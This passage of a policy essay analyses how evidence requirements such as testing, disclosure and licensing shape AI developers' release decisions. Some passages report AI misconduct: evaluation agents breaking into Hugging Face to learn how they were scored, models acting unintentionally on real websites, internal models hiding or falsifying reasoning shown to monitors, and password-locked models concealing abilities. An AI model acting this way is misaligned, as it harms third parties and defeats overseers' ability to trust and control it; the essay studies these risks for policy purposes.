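The EU AI Act (2024) requires more. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If it puts such a model on the European market, it must test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The EU's code of practice for these models (2025) gives the details, including a safety report that the developer should send to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the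 market. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show another way that it complies with the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US federal government has relied on the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order called for a voluntary framework covering models that reach a certain level on a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can ask during development whether its model is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew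 the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order provided the basis for workable regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI's announcement confirms that the government asked for the limited launch, but it doesn't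 show that OpenAI agreed because it feared export controls.

The administration finalized the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had seen it. In early November, the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer that hasn't seen the framework can't judge how much testing would satisfy the government, or whether the government will apply the same standard next time.

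Companies also set requirements for themselves. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" dangerous capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. These frameworks can apply to a model earlier than most of the laws do, but the companies can rewrite them. The April 2025 framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

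| | During training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (large developers) | Published safety framework | Summary of any risk assessment to the state, normally every three months | Public summary of risk assessments |
| RAISE Act (large developers) | Disclosure statement and published safety framework | As in California, on a schedule the state accepts | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code | Notice to the Commission | No duties if use is purely internal | Risk assessment and report to the AI Office |
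| US voluntary framework | Developer may ask whether its model is covered | Nothing in the executive order | Government access up to 30 days before trusted partners |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Safeguards for "Critical" capabilities | Safeguards for "Critical" capabilities | Safeguards for "High" capabilities |

### Keeping the model inside the company

Most of the evidence is due at release, so a developer can avoid much of it by not releasing. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people there are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones. Unreleased models are already useful to their developers. For example, an Anthropic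 mathematician used one, a version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

If a government demanded strong evidence before release, using models internally would be an obvious alternative. But these debates aren't evidence that strict rules lead developers to do this. The sources' concern is that nobody can reliably control the models, and some employees fear that executives will put profits first and release them anyway.

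Being able to use a model internally weakens a developer's incentive to test it for release only if releasing it means giving something up. If the developer can sell access and still use the model internally as much as before, it gains as much from release as it would if internal use were worthless, so its incentive to test is the same. But serving customers takes up scarce computer chips, and rivals can learn from a public model's answers. Because of these drawbacks, the developer gains only the difference between the model's value when released and its value when kept internal.

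In the earlier static example with a fixed testing cost, approval was worth 100 and the strictest standard the applicant would accept was 0.75. That limit is proportional to the value approval adds. Suppose the product is an AI model worth 100 if released and 20 if used only internally. Approval then adds only 80, so the limit falls to 0.6. If the model is worth 40 internally, the limit is 0.45, and a regulator with a break-even belief of 0.5 could gain nothing from any standard the developer would accept.

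An unreleased model can do harm, whereas a drug that stays in the laboratory can't hurt patients. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. If a regulator's requirements lead a developer to keep a model internal, the regulator loses the evidence, but part of the risk remains.

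The state laws only partly address this risk. Large developers must describe how they manage the dangers of internal use, including the danger that a model gets around its controls. They must also send the state summaries of "any" assessment of those dangers. The public can't see these summaries, and neither law specifies what an assessment must contain. The laws also define reportable incidents narrowly. If an internal model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or causing catastrophic damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

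Some of Mills's sources want the strongest models to stay inside the companies while outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Whether that counts as release depends on the product and the law. Under the state laws, release duties apply when a developer makes the model itself available to a third party, so a company that used a secret model to design drugs and sold only the designs would probably not owe a release report. The EU AI Act's introductory text is broader, exempting purely internal uses only if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

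### Limiting, delaying or moving the release

A developer that doesn't want to keep a model entirely internal can release it to a few customers first. This may be a sensible way to gather evidence, because the developer can find problems while few people have access. The state laws still apply, since they count any third-party access as deployment unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception makes it easier to bring in outside testers before publishing a report, but a developer might also be tempted to describe its first customers as testers.

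A developer can also wait, though the lost revenue can far exceed the cost of the tests. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month for ten months before rivals overtook it. If the evidence takes three months to produce, the developer loses $300 million. Giving early access to customers who provide a third of the revenue would recover $100 million of that. A requirement that the developer can meet quickly may therefore deter it less than a cheaper one that takes longer. Companies avoided some cancer trials for a similar reason, because patients lived long enough to make the trials slow.

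A developer can also release a model where the rules are lighter. In 2024 Meta withheld the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models from people and companies based in the EU, having earlier blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. That dispute was mainly about privacy and training data, so it is weak evidence of how developers would respond to safety tests, but it shows that a large developer will sometimes give up a market of 450 million people. Llama's weights were available for download elsewhere, and downloaded weights are easy to copy across borders, so rules that keep such a model off a country's market may do little to protect the country from its misuse.

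The American state laws give developers little reason to leave. Both legislatures found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the extra work is probably modest. A developer could more easily avoid some duties without moving. A company with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to provide a summary of its safety tests, however capable its model is, and a company that only builds on someone else's model isn't covered. A developer could also try to keep a model's training just under the threshold of 10^26 operations, although later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total.

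A developer can also avoid a new release report by updating an existing model. The laws require a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but they leave each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. A developer that counts few modifications as substantial could add new capabilities in a series of updates without publishing a new assessment each time.

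### Adding safeguards instead of proving they are unnecessary

A developer can meet a safety requirement by showing that its model lacks a dangerous ability, or by showing that safeguards will stop people from using that ability. The first gets harder as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections, which its policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not determined whether the model could give that much help. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the protections as a precaution. They included automated filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security against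 theft of the model.

Two months later, OpenAI similarly treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Suppose safeguards would cost a developer $20 million, and a study that might show they are unnecessary would cost $8 million. The study is worth running only if it has at least a 40 percent chance of saving the $20 million. As models get closer to the dangerous level, that chance shrinks, and at some point the developer skips the study and buys the safeguards. The public gets the protection, but nobody learns exactly how dangerous the model is.

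This is a reasonable exchange if the safeguards work, so the developer needs evidence that they do. That evidence can be easier to get, because testers can spend weeks trying to bypass a filter, while a study of whether a model would help a novice build a weapon has to stop well before the novice builds one. But a filter that has survived every known attack may fail against a new one. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also remove many of its safeguards, and filters against dangerous questions do little about a model that escapes its developer's control. Safeguards are therefore a better substitute for proof when the developer hosts the model itself and the main danger is misuse by customers.

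### The incentive not to look

Some requirements apply only once a developer has found a problem, which gives the developer a reason not to look for one. Suppose the developer in the last example thinks there is a 30 percent chance its model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost the developer an average of $10 million in lawsuits and lost business. The $8 million study is always correct, and safeguards remove the danger. The developer's expected costs, in millions of dollars, depend on the rule.

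| Rule | Without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required only if a study finds danger | 3 | 14 |
| Safeguards required unless a study rules danger out | 20 | 14 |

Under the first rule, the developer skips the study. Even a free study would raise the developer's expected cost from $3 million to $6 million, because it might reveal that the model needs safeguards. A subsidy for testing therefore wouldn't help. Under the second rule, the same developer saves $6 million by running the study. Anthropic's policy in 2025 worked like the second rule, since the company had to treat a model as dangerous if it couldn't show otherwise.

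SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave developers some room to avoid producing evidence. A developer must give the state a summary of any assessment of internal risks, so one that makes no assessment has no results to report. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuse those made reasonably and in good faith. That defense is easier to make for a developer that has never seen a bad result, although a court might decide that it was unreasonable not to look. But large developers must publish how they assess risks and follow their own frameworks, including any tests they promise. They can later promise fewer tests if they publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

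Economists studied this problem in ordinary markets long before the AI laws. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) show that when buyers can't see whether a seller has tested its product, forcing the seller to disclose its test results can lead it to stop testing.

Suppose that 70 of 100 products are safe, that buyers will pay 100 for a safe one and nothing for an unsafe one, and that a test costs 1. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a seller who shows no result is hiding a bad one. They can't keep paying the average value of 70 for products without a disclosed result, because every seller would then test, reveal good results to get 100 and hide bad ones to get 70. Only unsafe products would be left without a disclosed result, so buyers would stop paying for them. Every seller therefore has to test and show a good result to sell anything, and expects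 to make 69 after paying for the test.

If the law makes sellers disclose every test result, and they obey, buyers can infer that a seller who discloses nothing hasn't tested. They will then pay 70 for the untested product. Testing would bring in 100 if the product is safe and nothing if it is unsafe, or 69 on average after the cost of the test. The seller therefore earns slightly more by not testing, and buyers end up with less information than they would have without the law.

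Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find a similar trade-off. Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms already know, but firms learn more under voluntary disclosure because they can keep quiet about bad news, so either rule can be better for society. The trade-off disappears under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm whether or not it was careless and so gains nothing by hiding the risk from customers. In the example with the $8 million study, a developer that expected to pay $100 million if it released a dangerous model would run the study under either rule, because releasing without it would cost $30 million on average.

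The case against mandatory disclosure also fails if the government can require the test itself, or at least see whether the developer ran it. It fails if a product can't be sold without evidence, because not testing then hurts the developer as much as a bad result. It is weak when developers would run the tests for other reasons. To sell a model, for example, an AI developer has to measure how well the model writes code, and some of those tests also show how well it could attack computers.

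The case for voluntary disclosure is even weaker for AI. It depends on buyers penalizing developers who disclose nothing, but many victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would never have bought anything from the developer. A customer who wants a good coding assistant may not care that the company has published nothing about weapons. Without pressure from buyers, a developer under a voluntary rule can remain ignorant of these risks and disclose nothing.

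A requirement to test wouldn't fully remove the incentive either. A developer required to test can still test carelessly, for example by giving the model too little time or poor tools, and then truthfully report that it found nothing. Drug regulators can check how many patients a company enrolled and what it measured. A developer's effort to bring out a model's abilities is harder to measure, so a regulator may need its own testers or outside evaluators with deep access.

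### When the test itself does harm

Testing an AI model can also hurt people outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Anthropic reported a milder problem in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During evaluations and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

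Drug trials can injure people too, but those people have agreed to take part, and the FDA can stop a trial before it begins. The owner of a website that a model attacks during a test hasn't consented to the risk, and the developer doesn't need a regulator's permission to run the test. The developer also bears only part of the harm, so it may take more risks in testing than the public would want. Requiring more evidence could make this worse if it leads developers to run more tests on dangerous models without better containment.

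Isolating a model from the internet during testing is safer, but it can weaken the evidence. Suppose that 30 of 100 models are dangerous and that neither of two tests flags a safe model. A realistic test with internet access catches 27 of the dangerous models, so 73 models pass, of which three, or about 4 percent, are dangerous. An isolated test catches only 18, so 82 models pass, of which 12, or about 15 percent, are dangerous. A regulator that required a 95 percent probability that a model was safe would accept a pass on the realistic test but not on the isolated one. A developer that used the isolated test would have to run additional tests, build a more convincing imitation of the internet or give up on release.

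A realistic setting may not be enough if the model behaves differently when watched. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. A clean result from such a model is weaker evidence of safety, and repeating the same test many times would do little to strengthen it.

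## How demanding should evidence requirements for AI deployment be?

A developer that can keep its model in-house will meet an evidence requirement only if release is worth the cost of the evidence. Ideally, every developer with a safe model would find release worth that cost, and no developer with an unsafe one would. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, call this the perfect market outcome and work out which rules can achieve it.

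### Which rules keep out only the unsafe models?

In their model, a provider of AI services pays a fee to enter the market and picks a license from a menu. Each license caps the provider's earnings at an amount that depends on its test results, like the graded licenses that Bates and colleagues proposed for drugs. Providers know how their systems behave, while the regulator sees only test results. A rule achieves the perfect market outcome if, after paying the fee, non-compliant providers can't expect to profit from any license and every compliant provider can expect to profit from at least one.

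Suppose a regulator requires models to refuse more than 80 percent of dangerous questions in each of two subjects, biology and hacking. Model A refuses 95 percent of the biology questions and 75 percent of the hacking questions. Model B's rates are the reverse, so both fail. A developer could send each question to A or B at random. The combined service would refuse 85 percent of each kind and meet the requirement, although neither model has become safer.

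Suppose also that the fee is 15 and that the license depends on the answer to one randomly chosen question. Under any license, the combined service expects to earn the average of what A and B would earn. If the service expected to earn 20 under some license, at least one of A and B would expect to earn 20 or more and would enter too. If the regulator offers only licenses that keep A and B out, the service therefore stays out as well. An honest single model that refuses 85 percent of each kind also stays out, because its results look the same as the service's.

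Singh and colleagues prove that a rule can achieve the perfect market outcome only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is non-compliant. If this condition holds, and systems exactly on the borderline also count as non-compliant, a suitable menu of licenses always exists.

A checklist usually fails this condition, because a mixture of two systems with different weaknesses can pass every item. A threshold on a single average satisfies it. The regulator could require a model to refuse more than 85 percent of all dangerous questions, with half the questions about biology and half about hacking, which would exclude A, B and their mixture. But a model that refused every biology question and only 72 percent of the hacking questions would qualify. The regulator could instead keep the checklist and also forbid mixtures of failing systems, but this would turn away some models that pass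 every item.

A rule that gives developers two ways to qualify is easier to enforce. Suppose a developer can qualify by showing either that its model lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards work, and each test sets a limit on an average score. A model is then non-compliant only if it fails both tests, so a mixture of two non-compliant models also fails both.

The proof assumes the evidence is a single draw. A regulator that asks the same system many questions can come much closer to the ideal, even with a checklist. Suppose a license is worth 250 to a developer that passes every test and nothing to one that doesn't. With a fee of 15, a developer enters if it has more than a 6 percent chance of passing. The regulator then has to set the pass mark at about 82 percent with 1,000 questions per test, or 86 percent with 100, to keep out a model that refuses exactly 80 percent of hacking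 questions and does perfectly on everything else. For a model that does equally well on every test, the table shows how good it must be before its developer enters.

| Tests on the checklist | Refusal rate needed, 100 questions per test | Refusal rate needed, 1,000 questions per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 84% | 81% |
| 10 | 88% | 83% |

With two tests of 1,000 questions, models A and B almost never pass, while a model that refuses 85 percent of each kind nearly always does. Many good models fail a checklist only when it has many items and little data on each. Some tests of dangerous abilities may produce little data, since a study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory is unlikely to involve thousands of people.

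The 6 percent figure is Tetenov's break-even threshold, the fee divided by the value of the license. The threshold could be much lower for leading AI models. If testing costs $20 million and release is worth $2 billion, a developer that knows its model is unsafe will still apply if the model has more than a 1 percent chance of passing. A regulator would struggle to show that its tests catch 99 percent of unsafe models. The regulator could add an entry fee of $180 million, which would raise the threshold to 10 percent, but a developer for which release is worth $150 million would then never apply. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that higher entry costs could strengthen large incumbents.

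### How the licenses performed in experiments

In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated three forbidden systems, each producing one of three outcomes slightly less often than the other two. A provider mixed them so that every outcome was equally common. The provider got a profitable license from a regulator that compared the results with each forbidden system separately, but not from one that also forbade mixtures.

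The second experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier trained in the usual way often relied on the background. A second classifier, trained to do well on the hardest group of photographs, relied on it less. The regulator used 300 photographs to set its baseline. After that, the second classifier's license rose to the cap of 250, while the first classifier's license never recovered the fee of 15.

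The third experiment limited the gap between two groups' chances of a favorable decision to 0.6. Simulated providers with a gap of 0.45 entered the market, but those with a gap of 0.5 stayed out, even though they were within the limit. The test compared pairs of people, one from each group, and counted how often their results differed. If a system gives favorable decisions to 10 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other, the true gap is 0.5, but 58 percent of pairs differ, which left the provider little room to show that it was under the limit. A convenient measure can therefore make a requirement stricter than the regulator intended.

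These experiments show that the licenses can be calculated and that they distinguish between systems whose quality the researchers already knew. They provide little evidence about how developers would behave, because no real company had to decide whether to pay the fee, and none of the tests measured a dangerous ability.

### When a weak requirement makes products less safe

Many companies build products on models that someone else developed, so a regulator has to decide which company must meet its requirement. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak requirement on only the company building the product can make the product less safe than no requirement would.

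Suppose a hospital software company adapts a general-purpose model. The model's developer first brings it to some level of safety, and the software company can then raise that level. Customers pay more for a safer product. In the paper's simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and face no regulation, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. The same assumptions give these results when the regulator sets a minimum for the software company only:

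| Minimum level of safety | Safety the developer adds | Final level of safety | Developer's profit | Software company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Above 2.00 | no product | no product | 0 | 0 |

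At a minimum of 0.40, the developer stops investing in safety because the software company has to reach the minimum by itself to sell anything. The software company does only enough to reach it, so the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that this happens for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, when the minimum is just below the level they would have reached anyway. A minimum above 0.5 makes the product safer, unless it is so strict that neither company can profit and they build nothing.

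Requirements on both companies work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the software company must reach 1.0, the product is as safe as when only the software company must reach 1.0, but each company earns 0.25. Both are better off than without regulation, because each can count on the other to contribute. Under the one-sided rule, the software company earns nothing and would leave if it had a better option.

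The backfiring result depends on the details of the economic model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers several companies selling competing products built on one provider's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice. The companies bargain with the provider over fees, and accidents become rarer as the provider or any of the companies adds safety training data. In this setting, requiring a minimum level of safety raises safety investment, whether the requirement applies to the provider or to the companies. But strict rules reduce profits, which might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

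Neither paper tests its predictions on data about real companies. Tsoy also covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks. In both models, companies invest in safety partly because unsafe products lose them money, which is a weaker motive when the people harmed aren't customers. A further reason to require evidence from the original developer is that a software company knows little about how the developer trained the model, so a rule that demanded evidence only from the software company might get poor evidence.

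### How long can the tests take?

Since lost time can cost a developer more than the tests themselves, the length of the tests helps to decide which developers apply. Suppose public release adds 60 to a developer's profits, spread evenly over six months, after which rivals overtake the model. Testing costs 15, and the model has a 0.8 chance of passing. If the tests take *m* months, the developer's expected gain from applying is

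0.8 × 10 × (6 − *m*) − 15

A small developer faces the same tests, but release adds only 12 to its profits over the six months.

| Length of tests | Large developer's expected gain | Small developer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 25 | −7 |
| 3 months | 9 | −10 |
| 4 months | 1 | −12 |
| 5 months | −7 | −13 |

The large developer applies if the tests take up to four months, but not if they take five. Each extra month costs it 8 on average, so speed matters more to it than the price of the tests. A one-month test at full price leaves it with 25, while a free three-month test would leave it with 24. A regulator that wants more evidence from such a developer should first look for tests that can run at the same time or start before training ends.

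The length of the tests also affects how strict the standard can be. With a three-month test, the large developer applies as long as it has more than a 50 percent chance of passing. With a one-month test, a 30 percent chance is just enough. With a five-month test, it wouldn't apply even if it were certain to pass.

The small developer never applies, however short the tests are, because it would pay 15 to earn 12 even if the tests took no time and its model was certain to pass. If the model is harmless, the requirement has prevented a useful release without making anyone safer.

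### Should small developers face lighter requirements?

One remedy is to put developers or models into tiers with different requirements. California and New York do this partly by revenue, which spares companies that can't afford much testing. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a small company could release a model that helps people make weapons.

A tier based on danger needs a cheap way to sort models. Suppose a screening test costs 2, takes half a month and clears nine in ten small developers' models for release. A small developer then expects to gain about 8, so it applies. If the test flags its model, the developer gives up, because the full test it now faces isn't worthwhile. Some of the models lost this way will be safe, but the proportion of dangerous ones should be much higher than among small developers' models in general. The regulator could also subsidize the full test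 for flagged models. Since screening has already taken half a month, it would have to cover at least 7.8 of the full test's cost of 15 to make a one-month test worthwhile for a small developer with a 0.8 chance of passing. A flagged model would probably have a lower chance and need a larger subsidy.

The usual way to sort AI models is by the computing power used to train them, which a regulator can check before the model exists. Salvador (2024) proposes an approval system for advanced AI in *Certified Safe* and considers tiers ranging from simple reporting to full certification, but warns that any fixed threshold will become outdated. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of training a model with the abilities expected at 10^26 operations would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. Better algorithms would let developers reach those abilities with less computing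 power, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold unless it is lowered. Cheaper chips would meanwhile bring many more developers above the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

A regulator with a reliable record of every test could also relax its requirements for a developer with discouraging early results, as McClellan proposed for drugs. But a developer that gives up on releasing a model might still use it internally.

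### The case for approval gates

Salvador bases the proposal mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a model above a computing threshold, and permission would depend on the developer's security and its estimates of what the model will be able to do. During training, the developer and the regulator would agree on a list of requirements and on experiments to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and the regulator would repeat a sample of them without revealing which ones. Approval would specify where and how the developer could use the model, and any other use would be illegal.

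The main argument for such a gate is that a regulator sets a stricter standard than a developer would set for itself. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write in *An FDA for AI?*, as quoted by Salvador, that "firms have incentives to conduct more testing than they otherwise would". A gate also rewards developers for inventing better tests, because these bring approval sooner. Disclosure rules don't offer this reward. Salvador argues that liability is an unreliable substitute, since negligence would be hard to prove and a large enough disaster would bankrupt the company responsible.

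In the models of drug approval, this argument holds for applicants that stay in the process, but a stricter standard also drives some away. The proposal partly addresses this by covering internal use as well as release, so a developer can't lawfully avoid the requirement by keeping its model in-house. The developer can still choose not to train the model, or train it in another country. Salvador thinks the burden on small companies is a minor problem that subsidies can solve, but that the effect of added costs and delays on American AI development is a serious problem.

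The evidence from other industries is mixed. The FDA's median time to review a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it approved more drugs. This suggests that approval can become faster with practice. But critics blame regulation for much of the decline of nuclear power in the United States, although weak growth in electricity generation may also have contributed. Even an 11-month review would be far too long for a model that earns most of its money in six months. AI tests can run much faster than clinical trials, and the regulator could begin its work during training, but nobody has shown that a thorough review would fit into a few weeks.

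### Doubts about treating AI like drugs

Carpenter, who developed the model of early and late drug submissions with Ting, has doubts about applying drug-style approval to AI. Salvador cites three problems that Carpenter and Ezell raise. A regulator may not be able to list everything a safe model must or must not do, because the risks are new. It may not be able to trust the data that developers submit. There may eventually be so many developers "as to defy manageability".

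The first problem is the hardest to solve. A drug regulator asks whether a drug treats a particular disease at an acceptable risk, and it can count how many patients recover. A general-purpose model can do thousands of things, including some that nobody thought to test. The regulator learns nothing about the unlisted risks from a stricter standard on the listed ones, and meeting that standard may take time and money the developer could have spent looking for other risks. A longer list also causes more good models to fail some item by chance, as the checklist example showed. Salvador agrees that writing a complete list, and designing tests that demonstrate each item, would take much more research.

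Salvador is more hopeful about the second problem, because a regulator with full access to a model can repeat the developer's experiments and add secret ones. But this problem has occurred before in the aviation system that the proposal copies, where Boeing persuaded regulators to waive a requirement for its 737 MAX and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. AI developers could also submit a model modified to conceal its abilities, since researchers have built models whose abilities stay hidden unless a user enters a password.

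Salvador considers the third problem minor because few companies can afford to train a leading model. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast that by 2028 a model with the abilities expected at 10^26 operations will cost only $1 million to train, which many companies could afford. The regulator's workload would then stay small only if most of those models fell outside the threshold, including models with abilities that once seemed dangerous.

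### The case for light or voluntary rules

Many politicians and companies argue that strict rules would slow AI development in the countries that adopt them and let others take the lead. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The following month, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) quotes all three and argues against them.

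The companies have an obvious interest in light rules, but the argument for them has some support, because strict standards can discourage developers from producing evidence at all. A developer that only has to publish what it has found can comply without passing any test, so it has little reason to withdraw its model. A voluntary framework may also make sense while nobody knows which tests work, because a strict standard could commit everyone to bad ones. And if developers can easily release their models from a country with no standard, a strict country may lose both the evidence and the industry.

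This approach mainly produces evidence that developers would have produced anyway. It gives them little reason to look for unfavorable results, and it does nothing to deter a developer that knows its model is unsafe.

Abiri argues that regulation doesn't put a country behind. Leads in AI don't last, he says, so countries that give up safety rules for speed get only a brief advantage. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this view is about environmental regulation. One review of that research found that rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and encouraged cleaner technology.

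Environmental rules are an imperfect comparison because they usually apply to companies that already sell a product and would lose that business by withdrawing. A developer deciding whether to release a new model is more like a company deciding whether to bring a new medical device to market. Rogers found that patents and new companies increased after the FDA relaxed its device rules, which suggests that strict approval requirements can hold back innovation, at least where the regulator thinks it understands the risks.

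Because the leads that Abiri describes are short-lived, a delay of a few months matters less to a country, whose lead would soon have vanished anyway, but more to a developer, which may have only those months to earn money from its model. A government could reasonably decide that a four-month test was worth the wait and still find that developers didn't apply.

### Is it a success when a developer gives up?

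Supporters of strict requirements can reply that a developer with a dangerous model should give up seeking approval, and that a standard is partly meant to deter such developers. This argument is strong for drugs, because a company that abandons a harmful drug stops giving it to people, and companies with worthless drugs have the least to gain from a trial. The argument works for AI only if the developers that give up are the ones with dangerous models, and if giving up removes the danger.

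In Singh and colleagues' model, providers know how their systems will perform, so the providers that should stay out do. Real developers often lack this knowledge. Even after testing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic couldn't determine whether it crossed the company's threshold for help with weapons. If developers know little about the danger, they decide whether to apply based mainly on money and time. In the delay example, the small developer stayed out of a one-month test whether or not its model was dangerous.

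The benefit of deterring a dangerous model also depends on what happens to it afterwards. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and the public gains 1 from each safe model released and loses 20 from each dangerous one. Under a moderate standard, every developer runs the tests, which catch 15 of the dangerous models, and the developers stop using those altogether. The other five reach the public along with the 80 safe ones, for a score of 80 − 100, or −20. Under a very strict standard, nobody applies and the developers keep all 100 models in-house.

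If models kept in-house do no harm, as is true of drugs, the very strict standard leads to none and is the better choice. But if developers use the models internally, a dangerous one might do some fraction of the harm that releasing it would have done. The strict standard becomes the worse choice once that fraction exceeds a twentieth, because 20 untested dangerous models are in use. If developers under the moderate standard also kept using the 15 models that failed, the threshold would rise to a fifth.

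Nobody knows the true fraction, and it probably varies with the type of risk. Allowing only the developer's staff to use a model greatly reduces the harm it could do by helping criminals make weapons, but might not reduce the harm it could do by escaping the developer's control. A strict release standard is therefore easier to justify for misuse by customers than for loss of control.

When a strict standard leads a developer to withdraw its application, the public is protected only if the developer actually abandons the model. It could instead use the model secretly or release it from another country. If nobody tests the model, the public also loses results that might have helped other developers avoid the same danger.

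### Would a duty to test remove the way out?

A government could instead require developers to test every model above some threshold, whether or not they plan to release it. Developers could then no longer train such a model without producing evidence about it. The state laws described earlier come close to this only where a developer has promised such tests in its own safety framework. The permission to train that Salvador proposes comes closer, because it would depend on the computing power a developer plans to use, not on an application to sell anything.

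Such a duty changes the decision in the delay example. The large developer has to pay 15 for the tests whether or not it applies, so after training the model it would apply even if the tests took five months, since it would still expect to earn 8. The small developer would also apply after training its model, but it might decide not to train one. With a one-month test, it would expect to earn 8 from release and pay 15 for testing, so training would make sense only if internal use was worth more than 7 after the cost of training. Under the duty, a developer that gives up would do so before training rather than before release. This is an improvement if the model would have been dangerous, because an untrained model can't cause harm, but it is still a loss if the model would have been safe and useful.

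Training a model already costs the largest developers hundreds of millions of dollars, so the added cost of required testing would probably deter few of them. Long delays before they could use the model might matter more.

A developer under such a duty might still test carelessly, especially if it could use its model internally whatever the results. The regulator could give it more reason to test carefully by forbidding internal use until the developer has shown that the model is safe enough. In the earlier example of a model worth 100 if released and 40 if kept in-house, the strictest standard the developer would accept was 0.45. If internal use also requires approval, approval is worth the full 100, and the limit rises to 0.75.

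This works only if the regulator can enforce the rule. Salvador expects secret training to be fairly easy to detect, because few data centers can handle it, but considers secret internal use one of the hardest problems for any approval system. An employee could copy a model soon after training, and nobody outside the company would see it running. A duty that begins with training is therefore easier for a regulator to monitor than a ban on untested internal use.

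Suppose secret internal use would be worth $40 million to a developer, and a developer that is caught loses that benefit and pays a fine. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed $360 million to deter secret use. If it catches half, the fine has to exceed only $40 million. The largest fine under New York's law is $3 million.

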